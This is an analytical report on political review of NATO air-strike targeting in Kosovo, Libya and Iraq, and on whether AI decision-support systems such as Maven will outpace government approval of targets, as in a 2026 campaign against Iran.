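After the war, some members of Congress suggested that the United States should have acted alone to avoid the constraints of working within NATO. Cohen, the defense secretary, had already insisted that only a gradual campaign could have begun. He also told the Senate that the notion of the United States carrying out the campaign alone was "simply not true". Cohen and Shelton's joint statement, *Kosovo After-Action Review* (1999), listed the allies' contributions, including bases, transit rights, forces and diplomatic support.

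The bases alone make this a strong argument. Lambeth names 13 in Italy that NATO aircraft used, and others in Britain, Germany, France and Spain. Without them, the United States would have had to rely on cruise missiles, bombers flying from much farther away and a carrier that arrived two weeks late. It could have chosen its targets freely, but would have had far fewer aircraft to hit them with.

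If Cohen was right, the United States could not have used the allies' airfields without also facing their objections. Its choices were a slow campaign with the allies, a smaller American campaign from distant bases, or no campaign. Officers who complain about delay usually compare the real war with one in which the United States had the airfields but faced no objections. Of the three choices it did have, the slow campaign may well have been the fastest way to get Yugoslav forces out of Kosovo.

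Cohen and Shelton also argued that Milosevic's best hope was to split the alliance, and Hosmer agrees that NATO's unity helped defeat his strategy. Some of the time governments spent reviewing targets may therefore have shortened the war by keeping hesitant allies in it.

Cohen was defending a war he had helped to run, but others supported his main point. Some senior American officials told GAO they doubted the allies would have started the campaign if they had expected it to last almost three months. Admiral Ellis offered Lambeth a similar guess. These doubts are hard to reconcile with another claim in the joint statement, that the United States had warned its allies the operation could take weeks or months. Lambeth doubts officials' claims that they were ready for a long war, because NATO had to look for new targets so hurriedly.

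Cohen's argument shows that the allies needed a say in the bombing, but not that each review had to take two weeks. He conceded that the alliance had been "slow, in some cases too slow, to achieve a consensus". During the war NATO let commanders approve whole classes of target without further review, and no ally left, so some of the earlier checking may have been unnecessary. But the allies may have accepted the change only because Milosevic's expulsion of the Kosovo Albanians had hardened their attitudes, in which case they might have refused it in March.

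### Comparing the delay over Libya

No comparable average wait or count of pending targets is available for Libya. The closest figure is the pace of clearance, which Ritchie reports rose in July 2011 from about seven deliberate targets a week to 14 in a morning. Because this is the number of files the staff finished, converting it into a wait per file, like GAO's two weeks, requires the length of the queue. If 28 targets had been waiting, for example, clearing them all would have taken about four weeks at the old pace and two mornings at the new one.

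The Libyan air campaign lasted more than seven months, almost three times as long as the one over Kosovo, although no single government is known to have held a veto over the coalition's targets. The comparison is crude, because NATO flew far fewer strike sorties a day over Libya and the outcome depended on rebel forces on the ground, but it gives reason to doubt that lighter political review alone would have cut the Kosovo campaign to a few weeks.

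## What political review prevented and what it missed

Governments accepted the delay partly because they expected it to save civilian lives. Nobody can count the lives it saved, but the strikes that went ahead show which mistakes a president or a red card holder could have stopped.

### The civilian death counts

Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group that sent investigators to both countries, made the most careful count for Yugoslavia. In *Civilian Deaths in the NATO Air Campaign* (2000), it confirmed 90 incidents in which 489 to 528 civilians died. Its team inspected 42 of the sites and relied on witnesses, news reports and Yugoslav records for the others. The total excludes deaths the team could not confirm. Priest gives a wider range of 500 to 1,000, from international organisations and from journalists who were in Yugoslavia during the war.

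For Libya, Hansen reprints the findings of a commission of inquiry set up by the UN Human Rights Council. The commission investigated 20 NATO strikes and found that five had killed 60 civilians and injured 55. More than half of the dead were in Majer, a village near Zlitan, where a first strike on 8 August 2011 killed 16 people and a second killed 18 rescuers. The commission did not try to count every death in the campaign, and it used a lower standard of proof than a criminal court. It also had to discount the Libyan government's figures. According to a credible report, Libyan forces once took children's bodies from a hospital morgue and laid them at the site of a NATO strike.

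| Campaign | Who counted | Civilian deaths | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia, 1999 | Human Rights Watch | 489–528 | 90 confirmed incidents |
| Yugoslavia, 1999 | Organisations and journalists cited by Priest | 500–1,000 | Estimates for the whole war |
| Libya, 2011 | UN commission | 60 | Five of the 20 strikes it investigated |
| Libya, 2011 | Amnesty International | 55 | Victims it could name, in five places |
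| Libya, 2011 | Human Rights Watch | 72 | Eight strikes |

The Libyan figures overlap, so adding them together would count many people twice. They also leave out doubtful cases. Residents of Sirte told Amnesty that strikes on two military vehicles had killed more than 40 civilians, most of whom had run to the scene after the first vehicle was hit. Amnesty did not include these deaths in its count of 55.

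By Human Rights Watch's figures, 47 to 50 civilians died for every 1,000 strike sorties over Yugoslavia, and about seven over Libya. The Libyan rate is probably too low, because it covers only the strikes that investigators examined, but they would have to have missed roughly 400 deaths for the two rates to match. Governments reviewed far fewer individual targets in Libya, so less review of this kind did not lead to more deaths. But the campaigns also differed in other ways. NATO dropped only guided weapons on Libya, and the Council's ban on civilian casualties was itself a form of political control.

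### Risks that leaders knew about

Clinton, Blair and Chirac approved the strike on the Socialist Party headquarters in Belgrade knowing that planners had forecast up to 350 deaths, 250 of them in nearby flats. The missiles hit at 3.15 a.m. on 21 April 1999. Priest cites Yugoslav reports that this strike and the bombing of the state television building two days later killed 10 people in total.

The leaders' review may have helped keep the toll low. General Ralston had called off the first attempt because journalists were inside, and the Pentagon twice warned Western reporters to stay away. But the figure of 350 was a worst case, and an office building holds few people at that hour. Priest does not report that any leader asked for a night attack. The leaders certainly accepted a risk to 250 residents, because they thought the target was worth it.

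The decision to bomb the state television building was similar but had a worse result. The bombs brought down the top two floors, and Human Rights Watch counts 16 dead there. Priest's lower figure for the two attacks together rests on early reports, and she notes that no authoritative count existed. The French had already raised the danger to journalists. Priest does not report what casualty forecast, if any, the leaders saw for this building. Kenneth Roth, then head of Human Rights Watch, argued that NATO had crossed the line between military targets and civilian structures. If he was right, the leaders made a bad judgement about a risk they understood, and a longer review would have helped only if it had changed their minds.

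### The Chinese embassy

On 7 May an American B-2 bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and injuring more than 20. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA 'Nominated' Target NATO Mistakenly Hit* traced the error to a proposal the CIA had made two or three weeks earlier. The agency believed the building housed the Yugoslav army's procurement headquarters, which was several hundred yards away. Staff at the Pentagon, US European Command and NATO headquarters all checked the proposal. Reviewers at each stage were supposed to look for nearby sites that NATO should not hit, such as a hospital, school or embassy.

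None of them caught the mistake, because American databases still listed the embassy at an address it had left some years earlier. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, and William Cohen admitted that their "extensive process" for checking targets "did not correct this original error".

Adding reviewers helps only if they have different information. Suppose four people check a file and each has an even chance of noticing a mistake. If they work from separate sources, all four will miss it only one time in 16. They will miss it every time if they all look up the address in the same faulty database. A president is even less likely to catch the mistake than the staff, because he sees a photograph, a description and a casualty forecast that analysts prepared for the wrong building.

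The embassy bombing is weaker evidence against review by allied governments. The B-2s flew on the separate American tasking order, and neither the Los Angeles Times nor Priest reports that any allied leader saw the file. An ally whose diplomats had visited the embassy might have recognised the building. Several governments can bring independent knowledge to a target, but only if they see it and have their own staff check it.

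The difference between the embassy and the party headquarters suggests that political leaders can weigh a risk that someone has described to them, but will rarely detect an error in the intelligence that everyone is using. They have little chance to do either when the target is moving.

### The rule about bridges

Leaders also changed the rules after civilians died. Short told his audience of lawyers that two F-16s destroyed a bridge outside Nis, in southern Serbia, in daylight on about the 50th day of the war. It was a Saturday and a market day, he said, and about 20 civilians were on or near the bridge.

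These details do not fit any single well-known incident. The 50th day was 12 May, a Wednesday. Civilians died at a market in Nis, but Priest dates that to 7 May, a Friday, and attributes the deaths to cluster bombs and a missile. The closest match is Varvarin, a small town well to the north-west of Nis, where NATO bombed a bridge in daylight on Sunday 30 May. It was a market day and a religious holiday, and about ten people died. Short may have combined the two events in his memory.

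After the bridge attack, NATO's highest authorities told Short to stop bombing bridges in daylight, at weekends, on holidays and on market days, and to attack them only between ten at night and three in the morning. If the attack was the one at Varvarin, the rule lasted only about the last eleven days of the war. That would fit Short's complaint that in the final ten days he could attack only targets with a low risk of civilian harm. It would also mean that leaders acted late, weeks after NATO hit the train on the Grdelica bridge. Priest reports that 47 people also burned to death in a bus on another bridge before 7 May.

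Short objected that the rule made his crews predictable. He thought Milosevic would notice it within about 48 hours, after which the Yugoslavs could leave their bridges undefended for most of the day and wait for NATO at ten o'clock at night. He estimated that this made missions three to five times more dangerous. He offered no evidence for that number, and no NATO airman died in action during the war, but his reasoning is sound for any fixed timetable. Leaders were right that fewer people cross bridges at night. They could have kept most of the protection for civilians by varying the permitted hours, or by letting crews attack by day when they could see that a bridge was empty.

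### Targets that moved

Short could attack mobile targets without asking any government, and one of the worst mistakes of the war came from such an attack. A pilot over Kosovo bombed what he took for a military convoy and killed dozens of refugees. Short says the pilot was flying at 450 miles an hour in bad weather, under fire, and had one chance to identify the vehicles. Short watched the recording five times before he could see that they were tractors pulling wagons.

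A minister watching the same pictures would probably have done no better. Governments could influence strikes like this only through general rules, such as how sure a pilot had to be before attacking or how low he could fly to check the target. Priest mentions public criticism in allied countries that NATO kept its pilots safe at 15,000 feet while civilians died below.

### What was left after the zero-casualty rule

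In Libya, the Council's rule should have removed every strike with a known risk to civilians, so the remaining deaths should have come mainly from errors. The cases Hansen reprints mostly fit this. NATO accepted that a stray weapon might have killed five members of a family in Tripoli on 19 June. In Zlitan, on 4 August, NATO struck what it called a senior commander's control post and killed a woman and two of her children. Army officers had been meeting in another house about 50 metres away, but they had left by 2 August. The UN commission thought NATO had probably hit the wrong building. If so, the target file was out of date and had the wrong location.

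The commission confirmed deaths at five places, four of which NATO described as command posts or staging areas for troops. The commission found no physical evidence of this at the sites, and witnesses denied it. But its visits took place months later, and NATO would not give it enough information to settle the matter. The commission could not determine whether bad intelligence had caused the deaths.

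Political review may have been able to catch the problem with one strike in Sirte, because a reviewer needed no secret information to ask who else was in the targeted house. On 25 September NATO bombed a family's home, killing four children and three women. A relative who was a brigadier-general had visited that evening. Amnesty argued that NATO should have found out who else was there before attacking.

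### The Dutch strike at Hawija

A later strike in Iraq is a better test of the pattern, because investigators questioned the officers who could have refused it. In June 2015, Dutch F-16s in the American-led coalition against ISIS targeted a set of warehouses in the town of Hawija where ISIS turned vehicles into bombs. It was a deliberate target that the coalition had been watching since December 2014, so time was not short.

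The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), an official Dutch inquiry, reconstructed how the coalition approved the Hawija strike. American planners first proposed five 500-pound bombs, but their damage estimate exceeded the coalition's limit, which was then zero expected civilian deaths. They switched to one bomb of that size and five smaller ones, and forecast one civilian death by day, the guard at the site, and none at night. The target then went through a coalition working group, a coordination board and an American approval board, and Iraqi commanders also agreed to it.

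Two Dutch officers at the air operations centre in Qatar shared the job of red card holder. They noticed that planners had scheduled the "night" attack for 21:00, when people in Hawija went outdoors to cool off. One of them also remembered that worshippers from a mosque would walk home through the industrial area. They refused the mission at that hour. The American planner resisted at first because he would have to rearrange the tanker aircraft, then moved the attack to 23:58.

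The bombs fell just after midnight. The largest failed to explode, but a smaller one set off a huge store of explosives. An American summary, *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), lists 136 buildings destroyed and 127 severely damaged. According to the Dutch inquiry, at least 70 civilians died. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, puts the number at 85 or more.

The red card holders had acted on the danger they foresaw, which was to people in the street near a small explosion. The later hour could do little to protect families asleep in houses that the much larger explosion reached. The target papers mentioned about six detections of home-made explosives but gave no quantity. According to The Intercept (2022), the damage estimate identified a shed as the only civilian structure at risk. The American chief of targets said afterwards that secondary effects, meaning those of explosives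 already at the site, were "impossible to estimate with any level of accuracy".

That explanation is less reassuring than he may have intended, because if nobody can predict what happens when a bomb factory explodes, a forecast of no deaths accounts only for the bombs the aircraft drop. A red card holder could have raised this objection without knowing how much explosive was there. But past experience weighed against it. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the government said that earlier strikes on such factories had given it no reason to doubt the targeting process.

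The inquiry also found that the coalition had information about the neighbourhood that did not reach everyone who needed it. The warehouses stood in an industrial zone where people also lived, including families who had fled fighting elsewhere. Three residential districts surrounded the zone. The US Army's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations* records that the CIA had agreed to the target but warned of possible damage because of "the adjacent residential neighborhood". One red card holder told the inquiry that he did not recall anyone mentioning the CIA in a discussion of a target. He remembered an industrial area with no housing within a few hundred metres. One pilot said he had not known where the residential districts were.

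Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, by a group that monitors civilian harm, is more critical. It reports that documents released in 2020 show the red card holder knew before the strike that the risk to civilians could exceed the estimate. This fits his objection to 21:00, because he would have had no reason to ask for a later hour if he had fully trusted a forecast of no deaths. Knowing of that risk does not mean he knew how large the explosives store was.

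Hawija therefore only partly supports the pattern. The Dutch officers reduced a risk they knew about and missed one that the intelligence agencies had also missed. But the housing was no secret, and nobody had given the coalition false information about it. In an addendum, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026) repeated its conclusion that the Dutch and American militaries should both have known that people lived in the zone. It also found that the American commander knowingly took a risk by going ahead with limited intelligence.

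The Netherlands had made its own review weaker than it needed to be. Red card holders normally have legal and intelligence experts to support them, according to Utrecht University's project on remote warfare, but the Dutch officers in Qatar had neither. In October 2014 a Dutch officer there pointed out that he had to take the damage calculations on trust because he was not allowed to see them. The Dutch military intelligence service warned the chief of defence about the same problem that month.

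A stronger intelligence effort would have needed dozens of extra staff and nine months or more to put them in place. It would also have exceeded the troop limit that the government had promised parliament. That limit helped to deprive the red card holders of people who might have questioned the file. An intelligence officer might not have seen the CIA's comment, since the United States shared its intelligence fully with only four close allies, but he could have asked how much explosive was in the warehouses and who lived around them.

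Ministers later described four Dutch strikes that public prosecutors had examined. One was Hawija. In the second, the coalition's intelligence was false, and a supposed ISIS headquarters turned out to be a home. In the third, a car unexpectedly drove into the blast area. In the fourth, a badly adjusted targeting device led the crew to hit an empty building next to the target. Nobody had knowingly accepted civilian deaths in any of the four. We would expect this under a rule against strikes with expected civilian deaths, even if review works well, because the rule has already excluded the strikes with an obvious risk.

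### Lives that nobody can count

It is hard to count the people political review saved, because a refused strike causes no casualties. The clearest case in which review may have saved many people is the bridge over the Sava in Belgrade, which France would not let NATO bomb, because scores of volunteers were standing on it. But another government might have objected if France had not, or NATO might have waited until the bridge was empty. France's objection to long power cuts may also have protected hospital patients for a few weeks, but nobody has counted how many.

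Casualty forecasts are too unreliable for estimating how many deaths the refusals prevented. Planners predicted up to 350 deaths at the party headquarters, far more than Yugoslav reports recorded, and none at Hawija, where at least 70 people died. Adding up the forecasts for refused targets would therefore give a meaningless total, and it would leave out the targets that staff never proposed because they expected a refusal.

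Neither campaign had a period without political review that could serve as a comparison. The closest available comparison is between the periods before and after the Council began to approve categories of target during the Kosovo war. Priest writes that for about a month from mid-April, mistakes that killed civilians seemed to happen almost daily. Looser control may have contributed, but NATO was also flying more missions by then. Many of them were against troops on roads that refugees were using, and no government had reviewed those missions one by one even before the change.

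A fairer test would need a list of the strikes that governments refused, moved or altered, with the forecast for each and later evidence of who was at the site. It would also have to include the people Yugoslav or Libyan forces killed while targets awaited approval.

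## Whether political approval will slow AI-assisted targeting

In 1999 NATO's master target file grew by about ten targets a day, and more than 150 were still waiting for approval when the bombing stopped. Staff using AI tools could now compile a file of that size in days. Whether governments would then delay the strikes depends on how many targets they insist on reviewing.

### What the software speeds up

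An AI decision-support system collects drone video, satellite pictures, intercepted signals and reports from friendly units in one place. Image-recognition programs find vehicles and buildings in the pictures. Other programs compare a possible target with what is already known about it, rank it against others, suggest a weapon and a unit to fire it, and write the orders in the right format. Large staffs used to do these jobs on separate systems.

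The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes its spread through the US armed forces. The XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022 it was central to the corps's targeting, and 20 people were doing the work of 2,000. By early 2026 every American combatant command had licences for the system.

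That comparison counts only staff, not how long each target took or how many targets were correct. It also comes from artillery and missile fire, which is simpler to plan than an air campaign because nobody has to schedule aircraft and crews. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think similar savings are possible in the air tasking cycle, but the system they propose does not exist yet. Much of the data it would need is in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep in their own formats.

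NATO has bought Maven too. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reported that the alliance's operational command would start using it within 30 days. According to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), the system reached that status on 22 June 2026. It was also accredited for NATO's classified network, so staff may use it on real missions as well as in exercises.

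Reports differ on how complete NATO's Maven Smart System is. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) describes the capability as "full" without the qualifier "technical", while Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, published in November 2026, mentions only an initial capability. The software probably does what NATO ordered, but many officers have yet to adopt it. NATO still has to extend it to all its subordinate headquarters, and Colonel Arnel David, the American officer in charge, complained to Forces News about a "frozen middle" of colleagues who prefer PowerPoint.

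*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, mentions a European general who would like to identify 3,000 targets a day, about three times as many as in NATO's entire 1999 target file. The general's goal is to find that many targets, not to strike them.

### The strike rate over Iran

The best official figures for a recent high-speed air war come from Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced the first day's total at a news conference, according to The Sentinel's *US strikes 1000 Iran targets in Operation Epic Fury*. Defense One (2026) found the same figure in statements by US military units. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, published the later running totals in successive editions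 of its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026).

| Days since the start | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 13 | About 6,000 | 460 |
| 29 | More than 11,000 | 380 |
| 38 | More than 13,000 | 340 |

NATO listed over 5,900 military targets destroyed in seven months over Libya. The United States struck about as many in 13 days, though a struck target is not always destroyed, and the two commands may have counted differently. The American pace fell as the war went on, to roughly 220 targets a day between 28 March and 6 April, based on CENTCOM's totals for those dates.

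These figures do not show how much of the speed came from software. Caine said the opening strikes were "the culmination of months and in some cases years of deliberate planning". Staff had therefore prepared many of the first thousand targets before the war, and the first day's total reflects how many aircraft and missiles the United States could launch at once more than how fast staff could prepare targets. The rate in later weeks is better evidence of fast preparation, although planners may still have been using targets prepared before the war. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write only that press reports and Central Command's own statements suggest AI helped make the tempo possible.

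### Early use in Somalia

If AI made strikes reliably safer, governments would have a good reason to check fewer of them. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation, reports that civilian harm in Somalia increased after American forces introduced Maven, and found no evidence that the software reduced that harm.

The study compares harm to civilians before and after December 2017, when, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, US special forces began using Maven's image recognition at Baledogle, an air base in Somalia. Developers had trained the programs on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without Maven because the number of American strikes it assisted is classified. More frequent strikes or looser rules could also explain an increase in harm after that date. The study does not support the claim that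 AI protects civilians, but it cannot show that AI caused the additional harm. It also concerns an early version of the technology, used mainly to detect things in video.

Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria in 2019, during the American raid on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. Detecting a vehicle doesn't establish who is in it, so a program that is good at detecting vehicles can increase how often soldiers must identify the occupants in a hurry. No minister could have reviewed this strike, because the target appeared in the middle of the raid.

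### When approval becomes the limit

Slow approval could limit how much time software saves on deliberate targets, as two invented examples show. Suppose staff need three days to prepare a target and governments take 14 days to approve it, about the wait that GAO reported for 1999. Software that makes preparation ten times faster would cut the total from 17 days to 14.3, or by 16 percent. If a commander could approve the target in one day, the same software would cut the total from 4 days to 1.3, or by about two thirds.

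When reviewers cannot keep up with new targets, review limits the number of strikes. Suppose 100 targets arrive each day and governments can review 10. After 30 days, 2,700 targets are waiting, and the last one would wait another 270 days if reviewers took the files in order. The queueing rule used for 1999 does not apply here because it assumes a roughly stable queue. In practice, governments would review the most important files and leave the rest unread. Doubling the software's output might give them better targets to choose from, but it would not increase the number of approved strikes.

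The next table keeps the invented limit of 10 reviews a day and varies the number of targets arriving. The last column shows the share of targets that someone other than the governments would have to approve to stop the backlog from growing.

| Targets arriving per day | Daily growth of the backlog | Share that must skip government review |
|---|---|---|
| 10, about the rate in 1999 | 0 | None |
| 100 | 90 | 90% |
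| 340, the average over Iran | 330 | 97% |
| 3,000, the general's ambition | 2,990 | 99.7% |

If an alliance sent 64 percent of its fixed targets above the commander for approval, as NATO did in 1999, and 100 new fixed targets arrived each day, 64 a day would need higher approval. If officials decided on 10 of those a day, the backlog would grow by 54 a day.

Governments could also review targets faster. All 32 allies have access to Maven, so officials in a capital could in principle read a file while analysts are still building it. Nobody knows how much of the two-week wait in 1999 was spent deliberating and how much was spent moving papers between offices, so the saving could be large. But ministers would still have to read the files. Tollast and colleagues write that ministers became used to close involvement in sensitive operations during the campaigns against terrorist groups, when planning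 often took weeks or months. They think such involvement will be impossible in a war with hundreds of strikes a day, especially if the enemy is disrupting communications.

### Approving categories and delegating in advance

The simplest way to reduce the delay is category approval, which the Council used in 1999 and 2011. Ministers still decide the war's aims, which parts of the enemy's state and economy may be attacked, and how much harm to civilians they will accept. They no longer consider whether to bomb an individual target, such as a bridge, on a given day.

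Whether an individual target can be struck then depends on whether it belongs to an approved type. In March 2026 Britain let American bombers use its bases against Iranian missile facilities "involved in launching strikes at regional allies". Drone Wars UK's *The use of Fairford air base for US military strikes against Iran* (2026), a briefing by a group that campaigned against the strikes, asks whether an empty depot, a command post or a research centre counts as "involved". Someone has to make that judgement for every target. If a program sorts hundreds of sites into categories each day and staff accept most of its suggestions, its labels will in effect determine which strikes have political approval.

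Hart (2025) argues for pre-delegation in *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*. Hart, a retired air vice-marshal who spent more than 30 years as a Royal Air Force intelligence officer, writes that NATO struggled to deal with 20 to 30 targets a day over Libya, and that a war against an equally strong enemy would require hundreds a day. The enemy would also attack headquarters and communications, so a Swedish corvette, a Norwegian F-35 and Finnish troops in the Baltic might have to find and strike targets together after losing contact with their superiors, which they could not do if they had to ask first.

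Hart proposes a "command rheostat", named after the device that adjusts an electric current, which would let leaders vary how much they delegate. They would keep tight control during a confrontation short of war, and over strategic targets whose destruction might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. They would loosen it for enemy artillery and missile launchers, which he thinks forces must attack faster than people can decide. At the loosest setting, software would match the weapon to the target and direct the attack, possibly with no person directly involved. He accepts that this would require great confidence in the software and a lot of training for lawyers, officials and politicians.

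Hart's argument is convincing for guns and launchers, partly because governments did not review such targets one by one in 1999 or 2011. Letting a commander approve them would change little, but using a program instead would be a much bigger change, and the need for speed does not show that the program would be right. Hart expects digital systems to increase NATO's capacity more than tenfold without extra staff, but he offers no trial or calculation to support this. He is also a senior adviser to Oracle, which sells cloud computing, and he wants NATO to build its targeting system on it.

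Under pre-delegation, governments still judge how much risk to accept, where and for how long, but they can no longer respond to what they learn about a particular target. Tollast and colleagues warn that ministers will have to accept political responsibility for strikes they did not control, including some that kill many civilians. They quote a British defence official who pointed out that pictures of the damage now appear on social media at once and the public then demands answers from ministers. This pressure may lead ministers to set stricter limits just when commanders want looser ones. Strict limits can slow a campaign even when no minister sees a target file, as the zero-casualty rule did over Libya.

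Governments could also approve fixed targets before a war, when they have months to read the files. Burak Oktenli recommends something close to this in RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*. His example is the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Planners chose the targets and weapons well in advance, and the crews carried out the plan. But he argues that targeting that takes seconds could abolish the red card, because a national officer would have no time to look at the target and refuse.

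The danger of losing time for political review is real for dynamic targets, but Oktenli overstates it for deliberate ones. Fast software does not force a government to decide quickly. If the rules require a national officer's agreement before any strike, a file prepared in ten seconds can still wait a day for that officer. Governments would lose this time by agreeing to a shorter wait, probably under pressure from commanders with a long list of targets and aircraft ready to fly.

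Early approval also goes out of date. On the first day of the 2026 war, an American missile hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 156 people, most of them children. Oktenli reports that the targeting data was about nine years old and blames the compressed process for the failure to check it. But if the school was among the targets that Caine said had been planned for months or years, the staff had plenty of time to check the data but did not. A government that approves targets in peacetime would need a rule that approval lapses unless someone reconfirms the information shortly before the strike.

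### Writing national limits into the software

A government could have its caveats built into the targeting system. Hart's rheostat is close to this idea, since he wants the system itself configured for different levels of human control. NATO's announcement about Maven mentions sharing data "while respecting national sovereignty" but does not describe automatic checks against national caveats.

Such a check would be easy to design for some rules. If a country forbids its aircraft to attack power stations, to bomb bridges except between 10 p.m. and 3 a.m., or to fly any mission with an expected civilian death, software could instantly compare every target with these rules and offer that country only the ones that pass. The red card holder would be left with the doubtful cases. This could remove a great deal of routine work without weakening the country's policy.

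Other limits are harder to write down. The Dutch officers who delayed the attack on Hawija relied on what they knew about the town's mosque and what people there did in the evenings. A program could apply a rule about mosques only if someone had thought of it beforehand. It would also apply the casualty limit to whatever estimate it received, and the estimate for Hawija was zero, so the strike would have met the limit. The only political judgment left would be the one ministers made when they wrote the rules, so they would need to review regularly which strikes the software had approved and change the rules when they disliked the results.

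The British defence ministry's plans for its own network, the Digital Targeting Web, tend towards this kind of arrangement. Tollast and colleagues quote slides from March 2026 that list "automation by default, human by exception" as one of the network's principles. Whether a national objection still has any effect under that principle depends on who defines the exceptions.

### Passing the target to someone else

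Software with data on which aircraft are free and which targets each country will accept could pass a target to another ally within seconds of a refusal, or never offer it to a country likely to refuse. Each government would still decide what its own forces do, but it would have no influence over whether the strike happens. If the software never offers it the target, the government may not learn that the target existed.

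Passing a refused target to another ally is reasonable when the first country refused because its law is stricter, but dangerous when it refused because of something it knew about the target, such as that refugees had moved into a warehouse. The reason must then reach the next air force along with the target. Tollast and colleagues see a risk that one ally will identify a danger to civilians while another ally's unconnected system marks the same site as a legitimate target. A shared system could prevent this, but only if red card holders record their reasons in it and their governments allow them to.

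Reassigning a target also requires a willing ally with the right aircraft and weapons, and a European force fighting without American help would have fewer such allies to choose from than NATO had in 1999.

A country that does not want to ask its allies can also keep the campaign under its own command. The United States did this for part of the Kosovo war, through its own tasking order for stealth aircraft, and for its whole campaign against Iran. CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Launch Operation Epic Fury* (2026) states that the operation began at the direction of the president. The North Atlantic Council did not command it or approve its target sets. That leaves only the attacking country's own political judgment and any conditions other governments attach to the use of their bases and airspace.

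### Whose consent the war against Iran needed

Those conditions mattered in 2026, because the United States could not fight the war entirely from its own territory and ships. *Operation Epic Fury and the US military presence in Europe* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research centre OSW, estimates that forces moved from Europe made up about a fifth of the American forces in the Middle East. They included some 30 F-35s and 36 F-15Es from Britain. The United States also based tankers and stored munitions in Europe.

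Several governments, most importantly Britain at the start, refused part of what the United States wanted. Under a longstanding agreement, the United States must ask before using British bases for its operations. Just Security's *The United Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran* cites press reports that the British government refused the first request on the attorney general's legal advice. The war began without British bases for direct attacks.

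On 1 March the prime minister, Keir Starmer, changed policy and allowed American forces to use British bases for the "specific and limited defensive purpose" of destroying Iranian missiles in their depots or on their launchers (Starmer 2026, *PM statement on Iran*). He cited requests from Gulf states and the danger to British citizens. OSW links the reversal to Iranian strikes on a British air base in Cyprus. American bombers flew their first mission from Fairford, in south-west England, on 10 March. On 20 March the government extended the permission to missile sites and other capabilities that Iran was using against ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon's mandate*.

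It is uncertain whether anyone in London approved individual targets, as Tony Blair had asked to do for the B-52s in 1999. Human Rights Watch (2026) noted in a letter to the attorney general that when members of parliament asked, the foreign secretary referred to "longstanding operational arrangements". In a parliamentary answer, *Iran* (2026), the defence minister Al Carns wrote that Britain considers permission to use its bases "on a case-by-case basis", which might mean for each mission or for each agreement. Langford reports in *UK confirms limits on US strikes launched from British bases* that Carns declined to say whether London could approve or refuse individual targets.

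Drone Wars UK doubts that Britain could review the bombers' targets before take-off. The bombers took their orders from an American headquarters, and during the 2003 invasion of Iraq some bombers from Fairford received their targets only after they had reached Iraq. If that happened again, no British official could have reviewed the target before the bomber left. Drone Wars UK opposes the war and is inferring this, and the government's silence is also consistent with a secret right of veto. But Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) also questions whether a limit to defensive targets is realistic in the middle of a war. Even a bomber from Fairford that attacks a permitted missile depot frees one based elsewhere to attack a target that Britain would not have permitted.

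Spain's refusal was broader. It closed its bases and then its airspace to aircraft taking part in the war, which "complicated" American operations, according to Channels TV's *Spain Shuts Airspace For US Planes Involved In Iran War* (2026). The Aviationist (2026) describes bombers flying over France or out over the Atlantic instead, which added many hours to each flight. SOFX's *Spain bars U.S. military from using its airspace for Iran war* reports that the White House replied that it did not need Spain's help. The Americans used more time and fuel, but the bombing continued and the refusal did not protect any known target. Some American forces based in Spain also still took part in the war, as OSW reports that three destroyers from the port of Rota went to help defend Israel against missiles.

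Italy refused to let some American aircraft land at Sigonella, in Sicily, on their way to the Middle East because Washington had not asked in advance, according to Arab News' *Italy refuses US aircraft use of Sicily base for Mideast operations* (2026). The government was enforcing its right to be consulted, and it stressed that relations with the United States remained good.

The Persian Gulf states are not members of NATO, but their consent probably mattered more. In January Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said they would not allow their airspace to be used for an attack on Iran, as Annahar's *UAE and Saudi will not allow Trump to use airspace* (2026) reported. Accounts differ on what happened after the war began. PBS News' *Gulf allies privately make case to keep fighting* says the Gulf countries hosted bases from which the United States launched strikes, while MEED's *GCC wrestles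 with costly compromise* (2026) says their governments publicly denied this. They may have privately given permission that they did not want to admit to Iran or their own citizens.

In May, Saudi Arabia appears to have stopped an American operation by refusing the use of its bases and airspace. President Trump had announced Project Freedom, a plan to guide ships through the Strait of Hormuz, but it was suspended after two days. bne IntelliNews' *Saudi Arabia denied US access to bases* attributes the suspension to Saudi Arabia, which had earlier let American aircraft fly from one of its bases in support of the war. AFP's *Saudi banned US use of bases, airspace for Hormuz operation* (2026) cites two Saudi sources who confirmed the ban and said that American access for other purposes would continue. Middle East Eye cites a report that Kuwait also withdrew access. These accounts rely on unnamed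 officials, and fighting had also flared up in the strait, so the ban may not have been the only reason for the pause. But an American official quoted by bne IntelliNews said that in some places near Iran there was no alternative route.

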